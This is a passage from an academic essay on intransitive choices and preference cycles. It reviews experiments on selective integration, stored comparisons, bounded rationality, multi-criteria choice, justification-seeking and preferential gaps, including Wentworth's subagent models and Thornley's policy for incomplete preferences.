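Let w be 0.5, so that the lower score counts half. Against B, A wins on weather and expense, so it totals 20 + 15 + 5 = 40. B wins only on culture and totals 7.5 + 5 + 20 = 32.5. B beats C, and C beats A, by the same totals. The person chooses in a cycle because in each pair they take the holiday that wins on two of the three features.

Tsetsos and colleagues tested the model with bars of different heights. In their first experiment, 28 people watched two streams of nine bars side by side, at 400 milliseconds per pair, and then picked the stream with the taller average, with a possible bonus for accuracy. In some trials the averages were equal, but one stream had the taller bar in six of the nine pairs. People chose that stream 61% to 63% of the time in each of the three comparisons that made up a cycle.

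In another experiment, 21 people compared job candidates whose scores for intelligence, motivation and experience appeared as three pairs of bars. Each person saw the same three candidates throughout, and most made 162 choices for each pair of candidates. Eleven people significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, ten of them in the direction the model predicts. One chose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 81% and C over A 82%.

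Only three of the 21 significantly violated the triangle inequality, so most of the choice patterns could in principle come from someone who switches between transitive rankings. People gave extra weight to the last pair of bars they saw, and the order of the features changed from trial to trial, so their rankings could have changed with it. To check, Tsetsos and colleagues simulated this effect without selective integration for the two people most prone to it. Significant violations appeared in 3.2% and 0.15% of the simulated sessions, no more than chance would produce. *Recasting a biologically motivated computational model within a Fechnerian and random utility framework* (2017) later showed how to describe selective integration as a random utility model and how it relates to both conditions.

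A cycle among equal options does no harm, but the habit that produces it also leads to real mistakes. When the researchers made every bar in one stream slightly taller, people were more accurate if that stream was also the frequent winner than if it was the frequent loser, though they favoured it in both cases. This suggests that they were pursuing the aim they had been set and that the habit interfered.

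Discarding information can still make choices more accurate. Tsetsos and colleagues distinguish early noise, which affects how a person perceives each bar, from late noise, which disturbs the running totals. In one simulation, the bars in the better stream average 100 and those in the worse average 95, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the model adds up 12 pairs. A rough calculation from these settings gives the following rates of correct choices, where late noise has a standard deviation of 15 at each step.

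| | No late noise | Late noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bar counts in full (w = 0) | 89% | 75% |
| Lower bar counts half (w = 0.5) | 86% | 84% |

If one bar is 100 and the other 95, halving the lower one widens the gap from 5 to 52.5, which late noise is much less likely to reverse. But sometimes the worse stream has the taller bar more often, and the exaggerated gaps then favour the wrong answer. When late noise is large, the gain is greater than the loss.

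The advantage depends on the kind of noise. As early noise increases, the taller bar becomes a poorer guide to the better stream, and the best value of w falls towards zero. Amplifying both signals equally might work better still, but Tsetsos and colleagues assume that the brain's limited energy prevents this. In *Efficiently irrational*, Glimcher (2022) similarly explains inconsistent choices as the result of an optimal trade-off between representing values precisely and saving the biological resources this requires.

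In all four experiments, people with higher estimated late noise also discarded more (correlations of 0.52 to 0.81). The researchers conclude that people adjust to their own noise. A correlation is only indirect evidence for this. However, *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* also reports that selective integration adapts to noise in the decision.

### Reusing old comparisons

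An agent can save effort by storing the result of a calculation. If it stores one number for each option and always takes the option with the higher number, its choices cannot form a cycle, however inaccurate the numbers are. A cycle can arise if the agent instead stores the results of comparisons between options, or if it uses an option's old value in one comparison and its new value in another.

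Thorstad describes a shopper who compares two cereals carefully once, then buys the winner by default until something prompts her to think again. Adding a third cereal can produce a cycle. In January she decides that muesli is better than granola and granola is better than oats. Over the next few months the muesli gets more expensive and its box gets smaller. She notices, but she doesn't rethink her choice. One week in June she takes muesli over granola and granola over oats, both by default. That week she also has to choose between muesli and oats, which she has never compared directly. She thinks about it and takes the oats.

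If she had thought about all three pairs that week, she would have ranked granola first, oats second and muesli last. Her only mistake was relying on an outdated comparison between muesli and granola. Neither her tastes nor her information changed between the three choices, so premise 2 holds and premise 4 fails.

Thorstad uses the two-cereal case to argue that stored choices make preferences inconsistent. The shopper takes muesli by default one week and granola the next, though the only relevant change is that she has thought again. If she passed up a ten-cent discount on granola in the first week, she would seem to strictly prefer muesli, and passing up a similar discount on muesli the next week would seem to show the opposite preference.

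But a shopper who buys by default may not have compared any cereals that week. If she didn't, the ten cents she gave up are weak evidence of how she ranks them. Payment is therefore less reliable evidence of strict preference, since an agent can pay for an option because it has not reconsidered an old decision.

Some agents may have no stored ranking. Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, draws on research suggesting that people often construct their preferences when they face a decision. Kim argues that this challenges the traditional demand for coherence among all of a person's beliefs and desires. If the shopper decides afresh each time, using whatever considerations occur to her, there may be no overall ranking for her to miscalculate, in which case premise 5 fails instead of premise 4.

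### Judging the procedure

A bounded agent that makes a bad choice may still be using the best procedure available to it. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, called a program bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment. Resource-rational analysis, which Lieder and Griffiths set out in a 2020 paper of that name, applies a similar idea to human thinking. It looks for the procedure with the highest value of

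expected utility of the choices − expected cost of making them.

The car buyer shows how such a procedure can produce cycles. Suppose a star is worth $600 to her and she is equally likely to face any of the three pairs. The effort costs in this table are invented.

| Procedure | Average loss from wrong choices | Cost of effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the cheapest car | $400 | $0 | $400 |
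| Settle close prices by safety | $200 | $20 | $220 |
| Weigh price against safety every time | $0 | $300 | $300 |

The second procedure is the best of the three, and the only one that produces a cycle. Always taking the cheapest car gives the transitive ranking C, B, A, which is wrong about every pair. Weighing everything gives the right ranking, but the extra effort outweighs the benefit.

If an observer may invent any limits and penalties on computation, this kind of analysis can make almost any behaviour look like the best an agent could do, and it becomes as uninformative as unrestricted splitting of options. The explanation is informative only if there is separate evidence of the limits. Tsetsos and colleagues, for example, estimated each person's late noise, but they did so from the same choices that the model was meant to explain, so an independent measure would be better.

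### Whether incoherence is costly

If coherent choices take effort, it matters how much harm incoherent ones do. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, argue that there is little evidence that they do any. Their review, which Filipović cites, found no evidence that people get money-pumped.

In a preference reversal, a person chooses one lottery over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose someone prefers lottery A to lottery B but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader sells her B for $5, swaps it for A, which she prefers, and buys A back for $3. She ends up with no ticket and $2 less than she started with. Of 1,036 articles on reversals and the principle they violate, only four tested whether people lost money in this way. In one of these experiments, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of trading. In another,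 reversals disappeared in all but two of 54 people after three rounds. A third found that the average loss per reversal fell by 39%, but that reversals became no less frequent.

Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that incoherence could be harmful even though evidence of harm is lacking. Their results can also be read less reassuringly, because if people stop reversing their preferences once a trader exploits them, incoherence does harm them and they notice. Incoherence can also be harmful without a trader, as when the car buyer loses $600 by taking C over A.

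They cite some evidence that greater coherence does not always bring greater success. In a study of 125 academics, mostly economists, those with more consistent beliefs about prostate cancer screening did not have more accurate ones. In an experiment with more than 800 people, those who violated standard conditions on choice over time and under risk earned more on average. However, neither study tested transitivity.

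Arkes and colleagues also argue that coherence can be impossible to compute. Someone with 3,000 beliefs would have to check 4,498,500 pairs for contradictions. At one second a pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days (they say over six years, apparently because of an arithmetic error). But transitive choices don't require such checks. An agent with 100 options can give each one a number and always choose the option with the higher number, without comparing all 4,950 pairs. Limited computation therefore makes it hard to choose both consistently and well, though choosing consistently is easy if the choices can be bad.

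Thorstad's main claim is that bounded agents therefore face a trade-off. More flexible procedures tend to give better judgments and decisions, but they also create more opportunities for incoherence. This seems to conflict with mathematical results about degrees of belief. Under common ways of measuring accuracy, moving an incoherent set of beliefs straight towards the nearest coherent set makes it more accurate, whatever the facts are. Thorstad replies that these results compare finished beliefs, not the procedures that produced them. An agent has to change its procedure to become more coherent, and the new procedure may be less accurate.

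In the car example, at $600 a star, the buyer's cycle costs her $600 over the three choices. Reversing any one choice would remove the cycle, but only reversing her choice of C over A would remove the loss. Reversing B over C would raise the loss to $700, and reversing A over B would raise it to $1,100. She needed the rule of thumb to make these choices, so she cannot tell which one to reverse.

The trade-off doesn't hold everywhere, and Thorstad doesn't claim that it does. If a star is worth only $300, the buyer's rule costs her $350 over the three pairs, while always taking the cheapest car costs her $50, so the simpler, more coherent rule is also better. Thorstad also cites the view that humans are less coherent than simpler animals because they think in more complex ways. But researchers found a cycle in a small worm's choices among three odours, which is a reason to doubt that this view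 holds generally.

A defender of coherence can reply that it is a special kind of rational requirement, which an agent may sometimes have good reason to break. Thorstad thinks this reply concedes that an incoherent agent can be doing exactly what it should. The defender could instead insist that agents always be coherent, but would then have to explain why they should accept worse decisions as a result. A third option is to weigh coherence against accuracy, which requires an account of how much coherence matters. All three replies concern what agents ought to do. An observer can conclude that the buyer's cycle came from her rule, and not from conflicting aims, without settling that question.

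### Agents that cannot see every consequence

Even an agent that reasons well will not know everything that follows from its beliefs. For example, it may know the definition of π but not the trillionth digit. Standard decision theory assumes that agents have worked out all the logical consequences of what they know. Two theories replace this assumption with requirements on how an agent learns.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) treats an agent's degree of belief in a mathematical statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Traders buy and sell tickets at these prices each day, while a separate process keeps proving new theorems. The paper requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. It describes an algorithm that meets this requirement but is far too slow for practical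 use. The algorithm's prices may be inconsistent with one another on any given day and become consistent only in the limit.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a related idea to choices. Their agent faces a long series of decisions and estimates its reward for each one. It also considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If an efficiently computable hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions.

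We can apply this to an agent that wants coins and faces the same trader every day. It can trade in a circle and lose 3 coins, or keep what it has and lose nothing. The hypothesis "keep what you have" predicts a loss of zero, and this is correct whenever the agent follows it. If the agent kept losing coins on a fixed share of days, its estimates would have to reflect those losses, and the hypothesis would keep predicting a better result than those estimates. The agent would then have to test the hypothesis and would find its prediction correct. So the share of days on which the agent trades in a circle must shrink towards zero.

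Both theories allow any finite number of mistakes, so a cycle of three choices, or of 300, is compatible with either. They rule out an endless series of losses that the agent could avoid with an easily computed strategy. They also take the payoffs as given, so an observer can apply them only after learning what the agent is trying to get.

### When the rule is all there is

Explaining cycles by limited computation assumes that the agent has an aim apart from its rule. Sometimes there is independent evidence of such an aim. Tsetsos and colleagues told their participants to find the taller stream and rewarded them for it, and the sizes of cities are matters of fact. The car buyer is harder to interpret, because nobody has told her what a safety star is worth. Suppose she keeps using her rule when she has plenty of time and a calculator, knows what it leads her to choose, and never regrets the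 result. It is then unclear why we should say that her preferences are consistent and that she keeps miscalculating.

If she always compares cars by her rule and stands by the result, we probably shouldn't say that she values a star at $600, because that claim would not help to predict anything she does. On Gustafsson's account of preference, she then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and her inconsistency is genuine. To explain her choices by limited computation, we need some sign that she would judge them by a different standard. For example, she might drop the rule if she learned that it often leaves her with a car that is worse value.

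One philosophical argument concludes that even an ideally rational agent with unlimited computing power might have cyclic preferences. The argument concerns proxies, features that stand in for something harder to judge. Taste, for example, is a rough guide to whether food is nourishing. An agent that wanted only nourishment and could calculate it exactly would ignore taste. But a diner may want tasty food for its own sake, and instrumental rationality, which concerns how well agents pursue what they want, doesn't require them to want nourishment instead. Proxies can also be messy. Comparing three dishes by taste, for instance, may leave some pairs unranked or produce a cycle. According to the argument, a rational agent that cares about a messy proxy may therefore have incomplete or cyclic preferences.

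The argument is convincing about what an agent may care about, but less convincing when it moves from a messy proxy to a preference cycle. If a dish tastes different depending on what the diner compares it with, perhaps it is not the same option each time. Anyone persuaded by the money-pump argument will also say that a rational diner must make the comparisons consistent before acting on them. Still, the argument about proxies does show that a cycle's origin doesn't settle what it is now, because a habit that began as a shortcut can become something the agent wants for its own sake.

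### Signs of a computational cause

If limited computation causes a cycle, the cycle should shrink when the agent has more time or computing power, or when the options are simpler. To simplify the choice, an experimenter could show the car buyer the cost of each car over ten years, including the expected cost of accidents, or give the job interviewer each candidate's total score. The experimenter can also rerun a computer program from the same starting point and allow it more steps. People are harder to test because they may also get tired, learn or change their minds during the extra time.

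Two further experiments by Tsetsos and colleagues suggest that more time alone may not help. People favoured the frequent winner about as much when each pair of bars lasted one second instead of 400 milliseconds, and the effect grew when they saw 12 pairs instead of six. These experiments didn't test for cycles directly, but they make it unlikely that people discard the lower bar merely because they are rushed. If late noise is the cause, people need help keeping the totals, which extra time to look at the bars won't provide. A cycle that persists when an agent has more time could therefore still have a computational cause.

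Each mechanism also predicts what should remove the cycle. If the car buyer ignores price differences under $1,000, her cycle should disappear when the cars' prices are all at least $1,000 apart, because she will then always take the cheapest one offered. Selective integration predicts no cycle if none of the three candidates wins on more features than its rival. The shopper's cycle should end when she thinks again about muesli and granola. These predictions can distinguish a fixed shortcut from a random error, but they can't always distinguish it from a preference. The response-time method of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues has the same limitation.

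The best evidence for a consistent aim would be that different kinds of help all lead to the same ranking. Suppose the buyer takes A over C when she has an hour to think, when she has a calculator, and when a friend explains the safety ratings, and that her other choices fit the same value for a star. We can then reasonably say that she wanted A all along. If the calculator leads her to A and the friend leads her to C, each kind of help may be creating a new ranking. The experimenter should also avoid telling her that her choices form a cycle, because she might then change one just to appear consistent.

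## Several objectives and missing comparisons

The inference from a choice cycle to a preference cycle also assumes that each choice expresses a strict preference from one overall ranking (premise 5). Some agents have several rankings instead. A job-seeker may rank posts by salary, by prestige and by distance from home, with no settled way to combine the three. Other agents cannot rank some of their options. Both kinds of agent can choose in a cycle even if the other four premises hold.

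### Counting criteria

In *Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), the mathematician Kenneth May tested how several criteria affect choice by asking 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. Partner x was very intelligent, plain and well off. Partner y was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and z was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. We can score each partner from 0 to 2 on intelligence, looks and wealth.

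| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| z | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, use the same nine numbers to show that choosing by a majority of criteria can produce a cycle. Someone who chooses whichever partner is ahead on more criteria prefers x to y for intelligence and wealth, y to z for intelligence and looks, and z to x for looks and wealth. Each criterion alone gives a transitive ranking, but an agent that counts criteria follows the cycle every time, unlike one that draws a ranking at random for each choice.

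Elections can produce cycles in the same way, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Counting the criteria on which one partner beats another ignores how large each lead is. Someone who added up each partner's scores instead, with any weights, would have a transitive ranking.

Seventeen of May's students chose in this cycle, and none chose in the reverse one. They may have counted criteria, but the results also fit students who were torn over two of the pairs and answered those arbitrarily. Two pairs were fairly close, with 39 students choosing x over y and 33 choosing z over x. The reverse cycle requires choosing z over y, which only five students did. If the students had answered the three questions independently at these rates, about 19 of them would have made the cycle and about one the reverse. Each student faced each pair only once, so the results don't show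 which explanation is right.

Even a student who did count criteria might not have cyclic preferences. If she believes that the partner ahead on more criteria is better, she does prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. But she may count only because she has to answer and cannot think of a better method. In that case she has three rankings and no overall view, and premise 5 is false.

### Criteria in order, and rationales without order

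Ridout (2020), in *A Model of Justification*, compares several other models of agents with more than one ranking. In a 2007 model by Manzini and Mariotti, the agent applies two criteria in a fixed order, using the first to eliminate some options and the second to choose among the rest. This model fits the car buyer who compared prices before safety, and so took A over B, B over C and C over A. If she sees all three cars together, she eliminates A because C is enough cheaper to rule it out. She keeps both B and C, since their prices differ by only $800, and buys B because it is safer.

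Manzini and Mariotti showed that if one option beats each of the others in pairs, an agent who applies two criteria in a fixed order must also choose it from the full set. The model therefore doesn't describe someone who takes A over B and A over C, but takes C when all three are on offer.

A 2002 model by Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler drops the fixed order. The agent has several rankings, called rationales, and each choice only has to be the best according to one of them. Two rationales are enough to explain a cycle of three choices, because the ranking ABC explains choosing A over B and B over C, and CAB explains choosing C over A.

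Two rationales can explain any choices between pairs, however many options there are, because every such choice agrees with either a given ranking or its reverse. If the agent also chooses from larger sets, the observer may need more rationales, but never more than there are options, because each option can be at the top of one ranking. Ridout concludes that the model has no empirical content. An observer can object only that an explanation needs implausibly many rationales.

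### Choices that need an excuse

In Ridout's own model, the agent has one true preference but also wants to be able to justify its choices. It picks the option it likes best among those it thinks a good and reasonable person might choose.

The main example comes from a 1979 experiment by Snyder and colleagues, who asked people to choose between two rooms with film projectors. A person in a wheelchair sat in one of the rooms. Participants typically chose the empty room when the two films were different, but not when they were the same. Ridout imagines a participant who makes three choices:

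- film 1 alone over film 2 alone
- film 2 alone over film 1 with the stranger
- film 1 with the stranger over film 1 alone.

These choices form a cycle, but the inconsistency may be only apparent. Suppose he likes film 1 alone best, film 2 alone next and film 1 with the stranger least, but thinks no decent person would avoid the stranger when the film is the same. His last choice then goes against his own preference. When the films differ, he has an excuse to sit alone, because a decent person might simply like film 2 better.

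If the model is right about him, we can infer his whole ranking from a fourth choice. Suppose that he takes film 2 alone when all three options are available. In Ridout's model, if he passes over something he likes better than what he takes, he must have thought it unjustifiable given the other options, and removing an unjustifiable option never changes what he chooses. If we remove film 1 with the stranger from the three options, he switches from film 2 alone to film 1 alone. So he thought film 1 with the stranger was justifiable when he could have film 2 alone, and he must have turned it down because he likes film 2 alone better. By the same reasoning, he likes film 1 alone better than film 2 alone, because removing film 2 alone also changes his choice.

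The result holds for any cycle of three options. The option chosen from the full set is in the middle of the agent's true ranking, the option that beats it is at the top, and the option it beats is at the bottom. Consistent choices reveal less. If someone always chooses in line with one ranking, that ranking may be his true preference or the only one he considers respectable.

However, the method gives an answer for every cycle of three, including cycles that don't involve excuses. The car buyer chose B from all three cars, so according to Ridout's rule her true ranking is A, B, C. That is correct if she values a safety star at $600, but if she values it at $300, C is the best car for her.

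An observer therefore needs separate evidence that the agent is looking for excuses. One approach is to vary the pressure on the agent to justify his choices. In Ridout's model, greater pressure leaves him with fewer acceptable excuses. If letting the stranger watch the participant choose makes the participant pick film 1 with the stranger from the full set, then he must also pick it over watching film 2 alone. Another approach is to compare people's reasons. In a 2004 experiment by Norton and colleagues, participants favoured a man over a woman for a traditionally male job, whether he had more education and she had more experience or the other way round. They said that gender had nothing to do with their decisions, and cited whichever qualification the man had more of.

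### How many objectives are too many

A rule that chooses whichever option wins on more criteria can also explain any choices between pairs if the observer may add criteria freely. David McGarvey proved in 1953 that majority voting can produce any pattern of results between pairs, given enough voters. Treating each criterion as a voter, the observer can make x beat y without affecting any other pair by adding two criteria. The first ranks x above y and both above all other options. The second reverses the order of the other options and puts x and y below them, again with x above y. Both criteria favor x over y, and they cancel out on every other pair. Ten options form 45 pairs, so 90 criteria are enough to reproduce any set of choices between them.

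The number of objectives matters less than what the observer can adjust after seeing the choices. Even two rationales explain too much if nothing determines which one applies. In Ridout's model, by contrast, a long list of justifiable rankings makes the agent more predictable, because an agent that can justify anything follows its true preference. May's three criteria were also informative, because he wrote them into the descriptions before anyone chose. If y becomes richer than x and nothing else changes, a student who counts criteria should switch from x to y. If she doesn't, the observer shouldn't keep the explanation by adding a fourth criterion, such as a sense of humour.

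### Options that an agent cannot rank

Cailloux and Destercke also describe a rule in which a large disadvantage on any single criterion acts as a veto. Under this rule, one option ranks at least as high as another only if it does at least as well on two of the three criteria and is less than two points behind on the third. Applying the rule to May's partners removes the cycle, because it ranks none of them against any other. Partner x is ahead of y on intelligence and wealth but two points behind on looks. In each of the other pairs, the partner who is ahead on two criteria is also two points behind on the third.

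An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it prefers neither and a small improvement to one still doesn't make it preferred. Suppose a musician can take a university post (A) or a place in an orchestra (B), and cannot say either is better. Let A+ be the university post with an extra $100 a year. She prefers A+ to A, but the two lives are so different that the extra $100 doesn't make her prefer A+ to B.

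No utility function fits her preferences if we treat the missing comparisons as ties. It would have to satisfy

u(A+) = u(B) and u(B) = u(A), but also u(A+) > u(A).

Suppose she holds A+ and someone offers her B in exchange. She has no preference against the swap, so she may accept. For the same reason, she may then trade B for A. She ends up with A when she could have kept A+, which she prefers. If she pays to get A+ back, she completes a choice cycle (B over A+, A over B, A+ over A), but only the last choice expresses a strict preference.

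Gaps also weaken the evidence from payment. An agent who pays to swap one option for another is not indifferent between them, but she may still have a gap there instead of a preference. The musician might pay $1 to exchange the university post for the orchestra because she has no preference between the university post and the orchestra with $1 less. She could pay for every swap in the cycle without having cyclic preferences.

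A small improvement to one option can tell the two apart.

| Offer | If she is indifferent between A and B | If she has a gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Either | Either |
| A+ or A | A+ | A+ |
| A+ or B | A+ | Either |

The second row is necessary because an improvement too small to notice would also fail to decide between A and B. The coffee drinker who cannot taste a hundredth of a cube of sugar, for example, would not reliably take the improved cup over the original, whereas the musician always takes the extra $100 when the posts are otherwise the same.

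Noise makes the test harder to apply. If the musician's view of orchestras varies from day to day by the equivalent of thousands of dollars, an extra $100 will barely change how often she chooses the university. An observer would need many choices to detect this change. Cailloux and Destercke mention another test, from 2006, in which Danan and Ziegelmeyer treated two options as incomparable if the person would pay a small price to postpone the decision. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a delay, though someone who expects to learn more about the options does.

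Cailloux and Destercke think that people's preferences are often incomplete. They cite a study in which 48% of 104 people chose to clean up a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year rather than partially for $250,000. Another 170 people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and the answers of only 12% implied that they preferred the complete clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke count an attraction to an option as a preference only if it persists over time and through irrelevant changes in how the options appear. By this definition, many people had no preference about the beach. But the definition also counts a preference as missing when a rule of thumb or a misleading question causes the change, so the study does not distinguish gaps in people's preferences from these other causes.

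### Committees with a veto

The musician lost out because she accepted any swap she had no preference against. She could instead accept only swaps to something she prefers. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes someone who won't exchange a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. An observer who took each refusal as a strict preference would conclude that this person prefers each pizza to the other.

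Wentworth compares the person to a committee that makes a trade only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. Each vetoes any trade that would lose its topping, and both welcome a pizza with both toppings. No series of trades can leave the committee with something worse, because no trade leaves a member worse off. The musician would likewise keep A+, since the member that prefers the university would veto B.

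A student who counts May's criteria is also like a committee with one member for each criterion, but this committee decides by majority, so its preferences can form a cycle. Wentworth argues that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, provided they contain no cycle. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension. Adding members to a committee with vetoes lets an observer represent more missing comparisons, but never a preference cycle.

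The account is less restrictive when preferences depend on the past. In Wentworth's example, someone prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth represents this by splitting New York into two internal states, one for each route. If an observer can split states without limit, the emptiness problem returns.

Wentworth later changed position after an argument from Nate Soares. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members of a committee can do better by giving up some of their vetoes. In its example, two friends, David and John, share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

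| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy are therefore like A+, A and B. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza on half of all evenings and can exchange it for anchovy, and on the other half they have an anchovy pizza and can exchange it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first exchange and David the second, so David gets an average of 2 and John gets 1.5. If they sign a contract to allow both exchanges, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni the other half. David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

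The contract needs adjusting if one exchange is more common than the other. Suppose they start with anchovy on 80% of evenings and mushroom on the rest. Allowing every exchange would lower David's average from 2.6 to 2.2, because he would lose anchovy too often. Suppose instead that David allows a random quarter of the exchanges from anchovy to pepperoni, while John still allows every exchange from mushroom to anchovy. They will then still eat anchovy on 80% of evenings, but pepperoni will replace mushroom on the others, raising David's average from 2.6 to 2.8 and John's from 1.2 to 1.4.

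Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to complete them. They acknowledge several weaknesses in the argument. For example, the members look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and they have to agree about which offers are likely. The effort of arranging the contract may also outweigh the gains.

### Remembering what one turned down

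The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who writes online as EJT, thinks that agents with preferential gaps need neither vetoes nor contracts. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley defends a policy under which an agent never chooses an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. The question bears on Thornley's proposal that AI systems with preferential gaps might be willing to let people shut them down.

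If the musician has given up A+ for B, then under the policy she refuses A and keeps B. She doesn't prefer A to B, so refusing A doesn't go against her preferences. The agent with cyclic preferences that resolved to refuse C, by contrast, had to act against its own preference. Thornley extends the policy to missed gains. If the musician holds A and knows that taking B will bring an offer of A+, she should take B. She may then keep B or trade it for A+, and she doesn't prefer A to either.

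*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves a general version of this result. An agent that plans ahead, and breaks ties by avoiding anything worse than a plan it could have followed earlier, never ends up with one outcome when it could have had another that it prefers. The proof also covers agents that are uncertain what will happen, if they reason backwards from the end.

Gustafsson objects that the musician has no reason to refuse A once she holds B, because she can no longer get A+, and A is no worse than anything she can still get. His objection follows from his view that rational choice depends only on the options still available. But Thornley needs only to show that the policy is permissible. If she may rationally either keep B or take A, it can hardly be irrational to keep B because she could once have had A+. The objection does show that her preferences alone don't stop her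 from ending up with A when she could have had A+.

Wentworth also objects that real agents seldom know what offers will come next. Thornley replies that they can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. Suppose that taking B gives the musician a 50% chance of being offered A+, which she would accept. She is then comparing A with a lottery that has equal chances of A+ and B. One commenter thinks she must prefer the lottery, since A+ is better than A and B is not worse. Thornley denies this, because preferring lotteries for this kind of reason leads to a preference cycle. We can see why from three lotteries whose prizes depend on the colour of a ball.

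| Ball | Lottery X | Lottery Y | Lottery Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A+ | A | B |
| Green | B | A+ | A |
| Blue | A | B | A+ |

X gives a better prize than Y if the ball is red, and she cannot rank their prizes if it is green or blue. By the commenter's reasoning, she should prefer X to Y. Similarly, Y gives a better prize than Z if the ball is green, Z gives a better prize than X if it is blue, and she cannot rank either pair's prizes otherwise. She would therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. An agent that starts out merely unable to compare some prizes can thus acquire genuinely cyclic preferences by following a principle that sounds sensible.

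### Whether the policy is consistency under another name

Other commenters suspect that Thornley's policy just produces complete preferences indirectly. One suggests that each decision adds a new preference, until no gaps remain. Another says that the agent's behaviour looks the same as that of an agent with complete preferences. Thornley answers with an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then declines to trade A for B+, an improved version of B. If its preferences were complete, the first two trades would show that it was indifferent between A and B, and it would have to accept B+.

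The example works only if the agent did not plan the whole series. An agent that ranked A above B+ and knew it could get A back for nothing could have made the same trades with complete preferences. A single series of choices may therefore not reveal a gap in the agent's preferences. The observer has to check whether, on separate occasions, the agent reliably takes A+ over A but sometimes takes A+ and sometimes B when offered those two.

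*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* illustrates the same point with a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up. But it picked the hay arbitrarily, so its steady progress doesn't show that it preferred hay. The paper also proves that an agent's past choices fill none of the gaps in its preferences if it foresaw every option it faces, and that some gaps remain even when unforeseen options appear, however many choices it makes.

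An agent with gaps in its preferences can therefore avoid losses as well as a consistent one can, as the commenters say, but this doesn't make its preferences complete, as they also claim. Thornley concedes that such an agent may have no reason to preserve its gaps. If it comes to prefer A to B, it will choose A, which it had nothing against before.

The policy can also mislead observers. Suppose the musician holds B and someone offers her A. She may accept if she hasn't turned down anything better than A, but she will refuse if she has given up A+. An observer who ignores the earlier offer will see her choose differently between the same two posts and may conclude that her preferences have changed.

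### Forced answers

Most experiments on choice make people pick one option, so a missing comparison between options gets recorded as a choice. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study what happens when someone with several priorities has to answer anyway. They consider a person helping to design a rule for automated decisions, such as which of two groups a runaway trolley should spare. The person may want to save as many people as possible, protect their own family, and avoid harming some groups more than others.

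The model separately adds up the weights of the priorities that favour each answer, giving s₊ for one answer and s₋ for the other. If the total s₊ + s₋ is very low, the person is indifferent. If the total is high but the difference between s₊ and s₋ is a small share of it, the person is in conflict. The numbers in this table are invented. A total below 0.1 counts as indifference, and a difference below 20% of the total counts as conflict.

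| What the trolley spares | s₊ | s₋ | Total | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strangers or one | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Clear preference |
| A plastic bag or an old sandwich | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Indifference |
| 1,000 strangers or one's mother | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Conflict |

Standard methods for learning preferences from comparisons use only the difference. They would treat the last two choices as much the same, because both differences are close to zero. Flanigan and Si show that these methods are the special case of their model in which conflict and indifference do not affect how people answer.

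They then simulated people who resolved conflict in other ways, such as at random or by following one priority. A program that learned from the forced answers made large errors by some measures and modest ones by others. When the simulated people could say they were undecided, the program needed considerably fewer questions. These results show how forced answers would distort an observer's conclusions if people behaved like the simulated ones, but not how often real people behave that way.

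Some priorities can make a person's choices look inconsistent even when the priorities don't conflict. Suppose someone wants an automated rule to divide unavoidable harm equally between two districts. Asked about a single accident, they may say the rule should spare the north. Asked about an identical accident later, they may say it should spare the south, because the south has already been harmed once. Both answers follow from a consistent view about the rule as a whole, though they seem to contradict each other. Flanigan and Si suggest that such priorities may explain some of the inconsistency in people's comparisons.

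May's students named a partner in every pair, so his results cannot show whether any of them were in conflict over a choice. A student might find every pair impossible to decide because each partner is much worse than the other in some respect. If she has to answer, she might always pick the partner who is better on more criteria. She would then choose in the same cycle however often May repeated the questions, so a test for random error would not reveal her indecision. Making x slightly richer would not reveal it either, because x would still be behind z on looks and wealth. It would show only if she were allowed to say that she cannot decide.

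## Genuinely cyclic preferences and the test of reflection

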